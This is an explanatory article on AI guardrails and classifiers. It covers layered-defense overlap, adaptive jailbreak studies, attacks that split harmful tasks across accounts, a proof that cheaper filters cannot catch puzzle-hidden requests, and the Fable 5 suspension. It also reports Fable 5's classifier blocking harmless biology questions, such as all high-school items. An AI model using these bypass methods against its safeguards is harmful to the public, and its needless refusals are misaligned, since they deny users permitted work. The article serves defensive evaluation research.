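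The comparison also doesn't isolate the guardrail's effect. The first design protected Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two protected Opus 4 and the last protected Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues also replaced half of the questions and changed the prizes between rounds. They argue that the choice of model matters little, since the classifiers had provided most of the protection in earlier tests. That is plausible for these models, but testing each one with and without the guardrail would have settled it. AISI's comparison of two systems released six months apart has the same problem.

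No one found a universal jailbreak for the final design in about 1,700 hours of attacks. Participants in the prize program found none for the previous design either, but experts outside the program did, using automated tools and substantial effort.

How far refusals fell depends on the baseline. Anthropic describes the final rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the 0.38% reported in 2025. But Cunningham and colleagues' rebuilt version of the first design refused 0.073% of traffic, and the drop from that rate is about a third.

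### Guards that anyone can download

Developers who can't build their own classifier can download one, such as Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma, IBM's Granite Guardian, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard or WildGuard from the research institute Allen AI. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard has no default rules, so the user has to supply a written policy. *AprielGuard* (2025) had to write one to test the model, so a published score for gpt-oss-safeguard partly measures the policy used in the test.

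Most comparisons of these guards report an F1 score, which combines two measures. Precision, *P*, is the share of flagged texts that really are harmful. Recall, *R*, is the share of harmful texts that the guard flags. The score is

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

and it is high only when both are high.

The table combines three comparisons. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) gives average F1 scores on six sets of English requests, and *RealGuard* (2026) gives scores for spotting harmful answers across five test sets. The last two columns come from *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025), which tested ten guards on the same 1,445 prompts.

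| Guard | Requests (F1) | Answers (F1) | Harmful prompts blocked | Harmless prompts not passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 76.2 | 65.1 | 22% | 3% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 72.4 | 64.4 | not tested | not tested |
| WildGuard 7B | 83.6 | 77.9 | 78% | 8% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B (strict setting for F1) | 83.9 | 81.3 | 82% | 9% |

Developers of competing guards produced both sets of F1 scores, but the ranking is nearly the same in all three comparisons. The gaps between the guards vary much more. Llama Guard 3 scored respectably on requests in *OpenGuardrails* but blocked only 22% of Young's harmful prompts, most of which came from collections of jailbreaks. A guard that recognizes plainly harmful requests may do much worse on disguised ones. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), also from the developers of a competing guard, reports that Llama Guard 3 missed 43% of the harmful texts on one test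 and Llama Guard 4 missed 38%.

Published scores may also overstate the accuracy of guards that trained on similar prompts. Qwen3Guard's accuracy was 91% on prompts from public collections and 34% on 145 new ones written for Young's study.

A newer or larger guard is not always better. Llama Guard 4 scored slightly lower than Llama Guard 3 in both F1 comparisons. Young also found that the smallest version of Llama Guard 3 (1B parameters) was more accurate than the 8B version, at 60% compared with 48%. However, nearly two-thirds of the prompts were harmful, so a guard could raise its accuracy by blocking more prompts overall. The 1B version blocked 58% of harmful prompts and failed to pass 36% of harmless ones, compared with 22% and 3% for the 8B version. When Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes on the same data and held the false positive rate fixed, the larger ones consistently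 caught more jailbreaks.

These comparisons all test the guard classifier without a chatbot behind it, so they can't show how much protection it adds to a model that already refuses many of the same requests.

### When two layers miss the same attacks

Companies often compare their safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, but an attack gets through only where the holes line up. Layering is appealing because multiplying the layers' small failure probabilities gives a much smaller one. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an example in which several layers all fail only once in ten billion cases, provided that they fail independently.

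For a model and one guardrail, the exact rule is

share that gets through = share that beats the model × share of those that the guardrail misses

Suppose 5% of attacks get past the model's safety training, and the guardrail also misses 5% of all attacks. If the failures are independent, the guardrail misses 5% of the attacks that get past the model, so 0.25% of all attacks succeed. But if the attacks that get past the model are also the hardest to classify, the guardrail might miss 60% of them, and then 3% of all attacks succeed.

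| Out of 1,000 attacks | Independent failures | Overlapping failures |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the model | 50 | 50 |
| Beat the guardrail | 50 | 50 |
| Beat both | 2.5 | 30 |
| Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts | 22% | 95% |

Testing each layer alone would give the same results for both systems, but a single attempt is twelve times as likely to get through the second. If every attempt has the same independent chance of success, as the last row assumes, the first system would probably block all of 100 attempts, while the overlap in the second makes it almost certain that at least one would succeed.

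Layers can miss the same attacks even if different teams build them without sharing anything. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites a classic result on software reliability by Eckhardt and Lee, who showed that separate systems can fail together just because some cases are harder than others. For example, suppose 10% of attacks are hard, each layer misses half of those, and neither layer misses any others. Each layer then misses 5% of all attacks, but 2.5% get past both (10% × 50% × 50%), ten times the 0.25% expected if the layers failed independently. An adaptive attacker makes this worse by searching for attacks that beat both layers.

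In a two-stage design like Anthropic's, the miss rates roughly add up, because the system blocks an exchange only if both stages flag it. If the first stage misses 2% of attacks and the second misses 3% of those it receives, about 5% get through. The second stage reduces false positives and running costs, but it can't catch an attack that the first stage missed.

The most direct evidence on overlap comes from Wang and colleagues, who tested Meta's Llama 3 8B alone and behind 13 guardrail setups. Averaged over nine kinds of attack, the success rate was 23.7% without a guardrail, 22.7% with Llama Guard checking requests and 13.5% with the best setup, which used a model called GuardReasoner. GuardReasoner reasons about each request before classifying it. One adaptive attack succeeded against nearly every setup, which raised these averages. Excluding that attack, GuardReasoner cut the average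 success rate from about 15% to under 4%.

For guardrails that check requests or the model's internal calculations, Wang and colleagues also report how many attacks each one missed overall, which makes it possible to calculate the overlap. The table uses 1,000 jailbreak prompts from public collections, 78 of which succeeded against the model without a guardrail, and assumes the model answered the same way each time.

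| Guardrail | Missed, of all 1,000 | Missed, of the 78 that beat the model |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 3% | 5% |
| GradientCuff | 6% | 21% |
| SelfDefend | 27% | 26% |
| Llama Guard | 56% | 79% |
| GradSafe | 60% | 99% |

SelfDefend missed attacks that beat the model about as often as it missed other attacks, so its failures were almost independent of the model's. GradSafe stopped about 400 of the 1,000 jailbreaks but only one of the 78 that would have worked without it, so it added almost no protection. Llama Guard and GradientCuff also did clearly worse on the attacks that beat the model. WildGuard missed too few attacks to tell whether the same was true of it.

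GradSafe and GradientCuff analyze the protected model's gradients, which measure how its output would respond to small changes. They may therefore fail on the same attacks as the model, although Llama Guard's failures also overlapped with the model's, and it doesn't use the gradients. The protected model is small and dates from 2024, so the exact figures won't apply to current systems.

Separate guards also tend to miss the same attacks. In Young's test, 291 prompts defeated at least seven of the ten guards. Given each guard's error rate, only about 140 would have done so if the guards had failed independently. Running two downloadable guards together would therefore probably help less than one would expect from their separate scores.

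Cunningham and colleagues found less overlap between guards that use different information. On about 7,000 conversations from human attackers, the probe's scores agreed less closely with a separate classifier's scores than those of two separate classifiers did with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers. However, this test compared guards only with one another. The probe reads the protected model's activations, so its failures could still overlap with the model's, as GradSafe's did.

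Overlap between safeguards' failures is hardest to measure in the systems where it matters most. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) compared seven safeguards and found that one of them, a guard model, blocked 96% of the attacks on a weakly protected chatbot. Its correlations with the other safeguards were close to zero, but mostly because it had too few failures to compare, so they are weak evidence that it fails independently. The other six gave inconsistent results when the researchers repeated the test, which also makes overlap look smaller than it is.

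Stronger safety training also makes it harder to measure how much protection guardrails add. Only about seven of OpenAI's severe biology attacks worked on GPT-6 Astra without its guardrails, far too few to estimate what share of such attacks a guardrail would miss. To estimate that share, testers would have to find hundreds of jailbreaks that work on the unguarded model and then rerun each one with the guardrails on.

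## Where do guardrails fail?

A guardrail can fail because it doesn't cover the subject of a request, because it can't interpret a request that the model can, or because an attacker keeps trying until something works. It can also miss a harmful task split into harmless-looking requests. And it gives no protection once people can download the model and run it without the guardrail.

### Subjects and companies with weaker protection

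Companies have protected their models against biological misuse much better than against other harms. AISI has often found it much easier to jailbreak models for other kinds of malicious request. Even within one subject, models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak. One reason for this uneven protection is that some classifiers cover only one subject. Another is that misuse is easier to block in some subjects without getting in the way of legitimate users. Few people have a good reason to ask how to make a virus more dangerous, but security engineers ask every day for help that a hacker would also want.

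Cybersecurity has been a weak point for guardrails in 2026. According to The Decoder, AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request tested, including multi-step agentic tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking how well the final version worked. AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that a cybersecurity jailbreak also led the US government to temporarily restrict Claude Fable 5 in June.

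Protection also varies between companies, and an attacker can choose which company's model to use. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that $58 was enough to find a jailbreak for Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain tested, and $24 was enough to find one for cyberattacks alone. Finding a jailbreak for Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. An attacker who needs only the kind of help that all four tested models can give can choose the one that is cheapest to jailbreak, however strong the other companies' guardrails are. Strong guardrails on the most capable model still help prevent misuse of abilities that only that model has.

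FAR.AI argues that companies could close these gaps with existing methods. Every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack, and other developers already use defences against each class in their products. That supports AISI's view that protection depends mostly on effort. But a company that copied these defences might still not be secure, because FAR.AI tested only a representative set of attacks and expects that a skilled attacker who learns from what works could find many more.

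### When the model understands more than its guardrail

Guardrails are usually smaller than the models they protect, because running a second large model on every request would be expensive. AISI warns that a more capable model can therefore be easier to attack if its guardrail doesn't improve too. An attacker may be able to communicate with the model in ways a weaker guardrail can't follow.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that in some cases no cheaper filter can close this gap. They start with a simple program, *G*, that writes innocent prompts. *G* can produce a great many different prompts, and a usable filter has to let nearly all of them through. The theorem states that there is a second program, *G*′, and a language model, *M*′, with two properties:

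- Prompts from *G*′ can make *M*′ produce harmful answers.
- No filter that runs significantly faster than *M*′ can distinguish the prompts of *G*′ from those of *G*.

The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that someone can create quickly but that nobody else can solve without a set amount of computing. The best-known design takes a random number *r*, squares it *t* times, and keeps only the remainder after division by *n*, which is the product of two secret prime numbers *p* and *q*:

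*f*(*n*, *r*) = *r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*

Cryptographers believe that anyone who doesn't know the primes has to do the squarings one after another. The creator knows the primes and can take a shortcut by replacing the exponent 2^*t* with its remainder after division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1). For example, let *p* = 7, *q* = 11, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10. The exponent is 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, so the answer is 2⁴, or 16. Ten squarings give the same result. With very large primes and billions of squarings, the shortcut saves an enormous amount of work.

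In the proof, the harmful request is locked inside a puzzle of this kind, and the puzzle is hidden in a prompt that looks just like one from *G*. The model has enough computing power to solve the puzzle, but the filter doesn't. The filter can't distinguish the harmful prompts from innocent ones, so it could block them only by blocking the innocent ones too.

The theorem proves that such a model can exist, but not that today's chatbots are like it. *M*′ is built to solve the puzzles and follow the instructions inside them. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that this behavior may be contrived, but reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them. Still, the theorem gives no estimate of how many undetectable prompts an ordinary model has or how hard it would be to find one.

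It also covers only filters that check prompts, so a guardrail that reads the answer might still recognize the harmful text. Ball and colleagues have a separate theorem about checking answers, but it applies when harm is hard to judge, as with a business plan that subtly excludes certain customers. Instructions for making a weapon are usually easier to recognize as harmful.

They conclude that filters outside the model can't guarantee safety. The probe in Anthropic's latest design reads the model's internal activations, so it isn't fully outside. If a model has to work out what a disguised request means before answering it, a probe may be able to use the result without repeating the work.

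### Why good test scores don't survive a determined attacker

Even a guardrail that understands every request can have blind spots, and a persistent attacker may find them. In February 2026, AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that an automated search had defeated leading classifiers deployed by Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies have since developed measures against the attack.

Researchers often test a new defence on a fixed set of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using attacks adapted to each one. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, the attack success rate rose from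 2% on a fixed test to 96% under adapted attacks.

Four of the 12 defences were separate filters. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard. These filters were much simpler than the classifiers Anthropic uses. The success rates are also probably higher than an outsider would achieve, because the automated attacker could see how confident each filter was, which a deployed guardrail would normally hide. But in a public competition against some of the defences, more than 500 people with only limited feedback together succeeded in every scenario. On a selected subset, they again succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases.

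Fixed tests are misleading partly because developers may have used the same attacks, or similar ones, to build the defence. They also mislead because attackers look for kinds of attack that the test left out. If a defence blocks all 500 attacks in a test, its failure rate is probably below 0.6%, but only for attacks drawn at random from the same collection.

Adaptive attackers' success rates against the same defence also vary between studies. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested several of the same defences, including MetaSecAlign and PIGuard, and found success rates of up to 50%, far higher than for fixed attacks but well below the 96% that Nasr and colleagues reported for MetaSecAlign. The 2026 study used different attacks and only 40 test cases per model, chosen because the model was vulnerable to them.

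Some filters do withstand repeated attacks. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that tried to extract secrets from a model and changed its strategy over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but a filter on the model's answers let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This task suits a filter unusually well because the developer knows exactly which secrets to block, whereas harmful advice has no fixed wording to look for.

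Nasr and colleagues argue that a convincing evaluation needs attackers who know how the defence works, have plenty of computing power and design their attacks for that defence. It should include skilled people as well as automated attackers, because people still find attacks that programs miss. Researchers also need to check apparent successes, since an attacker may fool the automated grader without getting any real help from the model. Even if a defence withstands all this, it may not be secure against other attacks.

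For guardrails, an evaluation should also report the false positive rate and how much effort the attackers needed. Nasr and colleagues deliberately left out effort because they were testing only whether each defence could be broken. A company that wants to deter attackers also needs to know how hard it is to break the defence.

### Harmful work in harmless pieces

A person can sometimes split a harmful project into requests that would each be acceptable from an ordinary user. A guardrail that checks one conversation at a time may then block none of them, even if it classifies every request correctly.

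*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that Anthropic reported in 2025. Attackers used Claude Code against about thirty targets around the world and split the operation into small tasks that looked like defensive security work. Anthropic identified the misuse by combining evidence from separate sessions.

To measure the problem, Brown and colleagues built a system that divided difficult cybersecurity exercises between separate accounts. A weaker model couldn't solve any of the exercises on its own, but it solved 37% to 40% of them with help from a stronger model that was never shown the full aim. At modest false positive rates, an ordinary monitor caught nearly all attacks that stayed within one conversation but only about 20% of those divided between accounts.

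They propose a monitor that compares requests across accounts. It scores each request for suspicion, groups it with similar requests from other users, and sends a group to a language model for review once enough evidence builds up. In simulated traffic, it detected divided attacks about 30% earlier than an ordinary monitor, with almost no delay for about 99% of requests. The advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew, which is a concern for services with millions of users.

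*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines a harder case, in which the service can't tell that the accounts belong to one person and other people make the same requests for innocent reasons. Suppose three accounts each send one question, and either one attacker controls all three and combines the answers, or three strangers are doing unrelated work. If the service has exactly the same information in both cases, it has to make the same decision, however much computing power it has.

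If a guardrail can't distinguish an attacker's requests from harmless ones, and the company lets it block only 1% of the harmless ones, it will also block only 1% of the attacker's. The tasks that Sun and colleagues tested had about four parts on average, so an attacker would get all four answers 96% of the time (0.99⁴), and more than 99.9% of the time with a second try at each part. To stop half of the first attempts, the guardrail would have to block about 16% of the harmless requests.

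Sun and colleagues tested ten defences on 91 tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same kinds of help. Each defence was allowed to block at most 1% of the harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. All ten, including one given exact information about what each request could contribute to a harmful task, either exceeded these limits or failed to stop the attacks. On types of task that were new to the defences, attackers succeeded at least 99% of the time on the first attempt and every time by the second. In one test, an attacker that adapted using only whether each request was allowed or blocked succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one that never changed its approach.

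The two papers are compatible. Brown and colleagues hid their attacks among ordinary coding and web conversations, so the parts of an attack shared something that most other traffic lacked. Sun and colleagues removed that clue by including harmless users who wanted the same things as the attackers. Comparing accounts should therefore work better for unusual requests than for common ones.

A service can better distinguish attackers from innocent users with information from outside the conversation. If innocent users mostly have long-standing accounts and attackers have to open new ones, a new account is a warning sign, at least until attackers learn to get around it. Sun and colleagues suggest linking accounts to real identities, making new accounts costly, or controlling how people can use the answers. Each measure reduces privacy or convenience for legitimate users.

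### Models that anyone can download

When a company releases a model's weights (its parameters), anyone with suitable hardware can run the model and decide whether to use a guardrail. AISI notes that people can also remove a downloaded model's safety training cheaply, and that the developer can't fix a weakness in copies it no longer controls. Downloadable guards such as Llama Guard can protect a business from its customers, but they can't protect the public from someone who runs the model privately.

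A developer could instead leave dangerous material out of the training data, so the model never learns it. AISI reports early evidence that this can remove some harmful abilities while keeping useful ones, but it is unclear how precise or effective the method is. It seems better suited to specialized knowledge, such as details about pathogens, than to hacking, which draws on the same skills as ordinary programming.

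Companies that keep their weights private can create a milder version of the same problem if they let customers train the model further or use it without some of the usual safeguards. This access may expose weaknesses that ordinary users can't exploit.

### Does a jailbreak spoil the answers?

Some jailbreaks make a model less useful, which gives the developer some protection even after the guardrail has failed. Researchers call this loss of ability the jailbreak tax, and Cunningham and colleagues saw it with Claude Opus 4.

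Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, measured it for Anthropic in May 2026. They applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and tested them on five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology. The questions were harmless, so that the researchers could compare each model's answers with and without a jailbreak. They calculated

relative loss = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / normal accuracy

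When jailbroken, Claude Haiku 4.5, the least capable model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6, the most capable, lost 7.7% when reasoning at maximum effort. The drop was also smaller in percentage points (7.1 compared with 20.4), so Opus 4.6's higher normal score doesn't fully explain the difference. Even when jailbroken, Opus 4.6 did better on every test than Sonnet 4.5 did normally. A jailbroken new model can therefore be more useful to an attacker than an older model with no safeguards.

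The protection shrinks because many jailbreaks make the model work out a complicated prompt before it can answer the question inside. A weak model often fails at that first step, while a stronger one can manage it and still have enough capacity left to answer well. The results fit this explanation, since jailbreaks that added more text generally caused larger losses, and Opus 4.5 understood some prompts that Haiku 4.5 could not. For simpler jailbreaks, the loss was small in every model above Haiku.

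The difference between Haiku and Opus 4.6 reflects reasoning effort as well as a better model. Zhu and colleagues used maximum effort only for Opus 4.6, and they found that extra reasoning reduced the loss substantially.

Jailbreaks still reduced performance more on harder tasks. The average loss across all the models was 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that needed the least. In a preliminary test, a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training worked as an agent on a longer task, and some of the jailbreaks reduced its performance by an average of 40%. Multiple-choice questions may also make a jailbroken model look more useful than it is, because real projects don't come with a list of possible answers.

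Most of the 28 jailbreaks no longer get past Anthropic's classifiers, so the average doesn't describe a typical successful attack. The jailbreak that got past them most reliably was also among those that reduced accuracy the least. On the three models that Anthropic protects with classifiers, it evaded them on 92% to 100% of a small set of harmful questions and reduced the models' accuracy by less than 5%. Developers therefore can't rely on the strongest attacks to make a model's answers much worse. Zhu and colleagues recommend that companies stop relying on this loss of accuracy when they argue that a model is safe to release.

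### Why a guardrail that can be broken still helps

AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested, and there are theoretical reasons to expect this to continue. Apostol Vassilev of NIST, the US standards agency, published a proof in May 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt. But the proof doesn't show attackers how to find a prompt that works. Every combination lock can be opened, but locks are still useful because finding the combination takes time. Vassilev aims to make the search require more resources than attackers have, by continually looking for new weaknesses, fixing them, and limiting the damage when an attack succeeds.

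Guardrails also make attackers easier to detect, because a failed attempt can leave a record. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, every failure gets flagged, and the company bans an account after ten flags. Each account then has about a 1% chance of success, so an attacker would need about 100 accounts on average. That is a serious obstacle if opening an account requires proof of identity, but a minor one if it requires only an email address. AISI recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many interactions instead of judging each one alone. Brown and colleagues had people attack their monitor for two months, and it also caught ordinary jailbreaks because the attackers reused similar prompts on different accounts.

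The third benefit is delay. Building an equally capable model quickly becomes cheaper, so dangerous abilities that only a few companies' models have today will later be available in models without guardrails. AISI argues that strong safeguards on the leading systems can create an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know about an ability but most attackers can't yet use it. In December 2025 it estimated that the best downloadable models were four to eight months behind the best private ones, which roughly indicates how long this period might last.

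The value of the delay depends on how people use it. A few months may be enough for software companies to fix flaws that a new model has helped them find, but is probably too short to develop and stockpile a new vaccine. The delay also ends early if another company releases an equally capable model with weak guardrails, so the benefit of one company's guardrails depends partly on its competitors.

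## What do guardrails cost, and which bypasses matter?

Guardrails that delay attackers also block some legitimate requests. Harmful requests are so rare that most of the requests even an accurate classifier blocks are harmless. Suppose one request in 100,000 is harmful and a classifier wrongly blocks 0.1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 requests, it would block about 100 harmless ones and at most one harmful one.

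If *h* is the share of requests that are harmful, *c* the share of those that the classifier catches and *f* its false positive rate, then

share of blocked requests that are harmful = *hc* / (*hc* + (1 − *h*)*f*)

In the example, about 1% of blocks are correct, even if the classifier catches every harmful request. For half of the blocks to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000.

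A false-positive rate of 0.1% affects some users much more than others. A coding agent may send hundreds of requests during one task. If the classifier wrongly blocks each request with an independent probability of 0.1%, a task of 500 requests has a 39% chance of at least one interruption. False positives also cluster by subject. If biology questions make up 1% of traffic and a classifier blocks all of them and nothing else, its average block rate is only 1%, but a biologist can't use the model for work.

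### Moving the threshold

The table shows the tradeoff between missed attacks and false positives at different thresholds, in a made-up example with ten million requests, 100 of them harmful. The scores of harmless and harmful requests form bell curves of the same width, with the harmful curve centered four standard deviations higher.

| Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests missed (of 100) | Extra harmless requests blocked per extra harmful one caught |
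|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (0.01%) | 38.9 | 16 |
| 10,000 (0.1%) | 18.1 | 430 |
| 100,000 (1%) | 4.7 | 6,700 |
| 1,000,000 (10%) | 0.3 | 200,000 |

Each further step down in the threshold catches fewer additional attacks and blocks far more harmless requests. Whether a step is worthwhile depends on how bad the two kinds of error are. If a missed harm costs *H*, a wrong block costs *C* and a request has a probability *p* of being harmful, blocking it is better when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or

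*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

If a missed harm (*H*) is 9,999 times as bad as a wrong block (*C*), the developer should block any request with more than a one in 10,000 chance of being harmful, even though nearly all requests near that threshold are innocent. Developers can't measure *H* and *C* precisely, but they can change both. Sending a blocked request to a weaker model instead of refusing it reduces *C*. *H* is small if an attacker could get the same help elsewhere, and whether they could was the central question in the dispute over Claude Fable 5.

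A high false positive rate is more tolerable when the classifier only flags conversations for review. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a system at Anthropic that has Claude assess each conversation right after it responds. On Fable 5, with a false positive rate of 1%, the system flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, those rates would produce about 13 false alarms for each correct flag. Interrupting users at every flag would disrupt many harmless conversations, but reviewers can start with the conversations that have the highest priority scores. The catch rates may overstate how much misuse the system detects, because Zhang and colleagues measured them against another classifier, which leaves out misuse that both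 systems missed.

In December 2026 Artificial Analysis, the testing firm behind AA-Omniscience, launched an index that scores models both on refusing harmful requests and on answering harmless ones. The index (*Toward a safer future*, 2026) combines four public tests with a new one that checks whether refusals hold up under common jailbreak techniques. A single score still requires someone to decide how many wrong refusals are as bad as one harmful answer, and a hospital and a games company would probably decide differently.

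### Fable 5's wide safety margin

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic offered Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic relied heavily on its classifiers to release the same model to the public.

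Anthropic set the guardrails to block many requests that it knew were probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. Requests, including disguised attacks, get through only if they look very clearly safe. Anthropic made the margin much wider than in any earlier launch, and the system sent blocked requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8.

Anthropic later published a list of what the cybersecurity classifiers should block, divided into four categories.

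| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find, scanning public systems | Allow many, but block a large fraction as part of the safety margin |
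| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, analyzing logs, studying how malware works | Allow |

A false positive rate can understate how much legitimate work such a policy blocks. If a company hires a security tester to break into its own network and Fable 5 refuses to help, the classifier has worked as intended, so Anthropic wouldn't count the refusal as an error. Two companies with equally accurate classifiers could therefore report the same false positive rate even if one blocks far more legitimate work.

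*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes weighing offensive risk explicitly against defensive benefit. It rates requests on how much they contribute to an attack, how dangerous and how technically complex they are, how much they help defenders, and how often legitimate users make them. The ratings depend on a request's technical content, not on the user's stated purpose, which an attacker can invent. The last criterion is sensible given the arithmetic above, because blocking a common legitimate request produces many more false positives than blocking a rare one.

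Fable 5's restrictions were even broader in biology. At launch, a tester who publishes as seconds0 gave the model 120 multiple-choice questions from a public academic test, 15 in each of eight subjects. The classifier blocked 43 of them (36%), including all 15 on high-school biology and 11 of the 15 on virology, but none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. The 36% depends on the choice of subjects, so it doesn't estimate how often the classifier blocked ordinary users. With only 15 questions per subject, a gap as large as the one between high-school biology and virology would arise by chance about one time in ten.

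seconds0 described the result as a misfire. Anthropic later said that it had deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, so most of these blocks followed from the policy. The cost of each was also modest, at least for questions like these, since Opus 4.8 answered all 120 in the same test. A scientist who needed abilities that only Fable 5 had would have lost much more.

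Users also objected to Fable 5's hidden safeguards against helping to develop advanced language models. Fortune (2026) reported on June 10 that Anthropic would make them visible after criticism from open-source researchers and from AI safety experts who usually agree with the company. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson said, while warning that users might see more false positives as the company refined its classifiers. When a safeguard is hidden, a user who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the model was incapable or the safeguard intervened.

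### Nineteen days without the model

Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. The model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. The US government learned of their report and imposed export controls on June 12, three days after the launch. The controls barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

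US officials saw the bypass as a serious security risk that the company would not fix. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, from the cybersecurity newsletter Resilient Cyber, summarizes the national security concern that if people can jailbreak a leading model into producing cyberattack tools, hostile groups can too. Anthropic's own description of Mythos 5 gave officials a reason to worry, since only the safeguards separated the public from the same underlying model.

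Anthropic gave a very different account in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It said that the government's letter gave no details and that officials had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It also said that the demonstration it had reviewed turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. It argued that if every company had to recall models over such findings, releases of leading models would essentially stop. The two sides may have disagreed more about whether there was a problem than about whether Anthropic would fix one.

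Anthropic then tested whether other models could do what the jailbroken Fable 5 had done. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of the exploit.

This is good evidence that the findings in the report gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence that the jailbreak itself was harmless. The other models had to match results already obtained from Fable 5, and those results may not have been the most dangerous ones the technique could produce. To find out, testers would have to use the jailbreak on vulnerabilities that weaker models can't find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos 5, but the tests it describes cover only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report.

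The company nevertheless trained a new classifier to block the reported behavior. On June 26, the government allowed some US organizations to use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on Fable 5. Fable 5 became available again the next day, 19 days after the suspension. According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

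The new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says the remaining cases may yield some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic has given no figure for that increase, so outsiders can't work out how many harmless requests the change blocks for each harmful one.

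If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do the same work, the fix did very little to make users safer, and its main benefit was presumably to help get the model back online. The suspension would then have disrupted legitimate users far more than any classifier, since it blocked every request for nearly three weeks. If officials were right that the jailbreak could have led to something worse, the fix was worth some extra interruptions in debugging. The dispute depends on what the jailbreak gave an attacker beyond existing tools, and the two sides had no agreed way to measure that.

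Later tests do not settle how much the wide margin helped. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives only lower bounds on the costs of jailbreaking Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so its figures cannot be used to tell which was harder to break.

To protect Fable 5, Anthropic also required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks. It acknowledged that this had real drawbacks for its relations with customers. Longer retention makes it easier to detect an attack spread over many conversations, but businesses with confidential data have to accept that Anthropic keeps a copy.

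### Narrowing the biology classifier

On August 7 Anthropic relaxed Fable 5's biology restrictions. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the change cut biology-related fallbacks, in which a weaker model takes over, by about 85% across Anthropic's products. Users could ask Fable 5 to interpret lab results, explain symptoms or help them study biology with far fewer interruptions, and health professionals could get more help with clinical work.

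The company had rewritten the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts inside and outside Anthropic, and retrained the classifier on new examples. It said that without a very broad classifier at launch, it would have had to delay the whole model by weeks or months. On that view, biologists temporarily bore most of the burden so that everyone else could use the model sooner.

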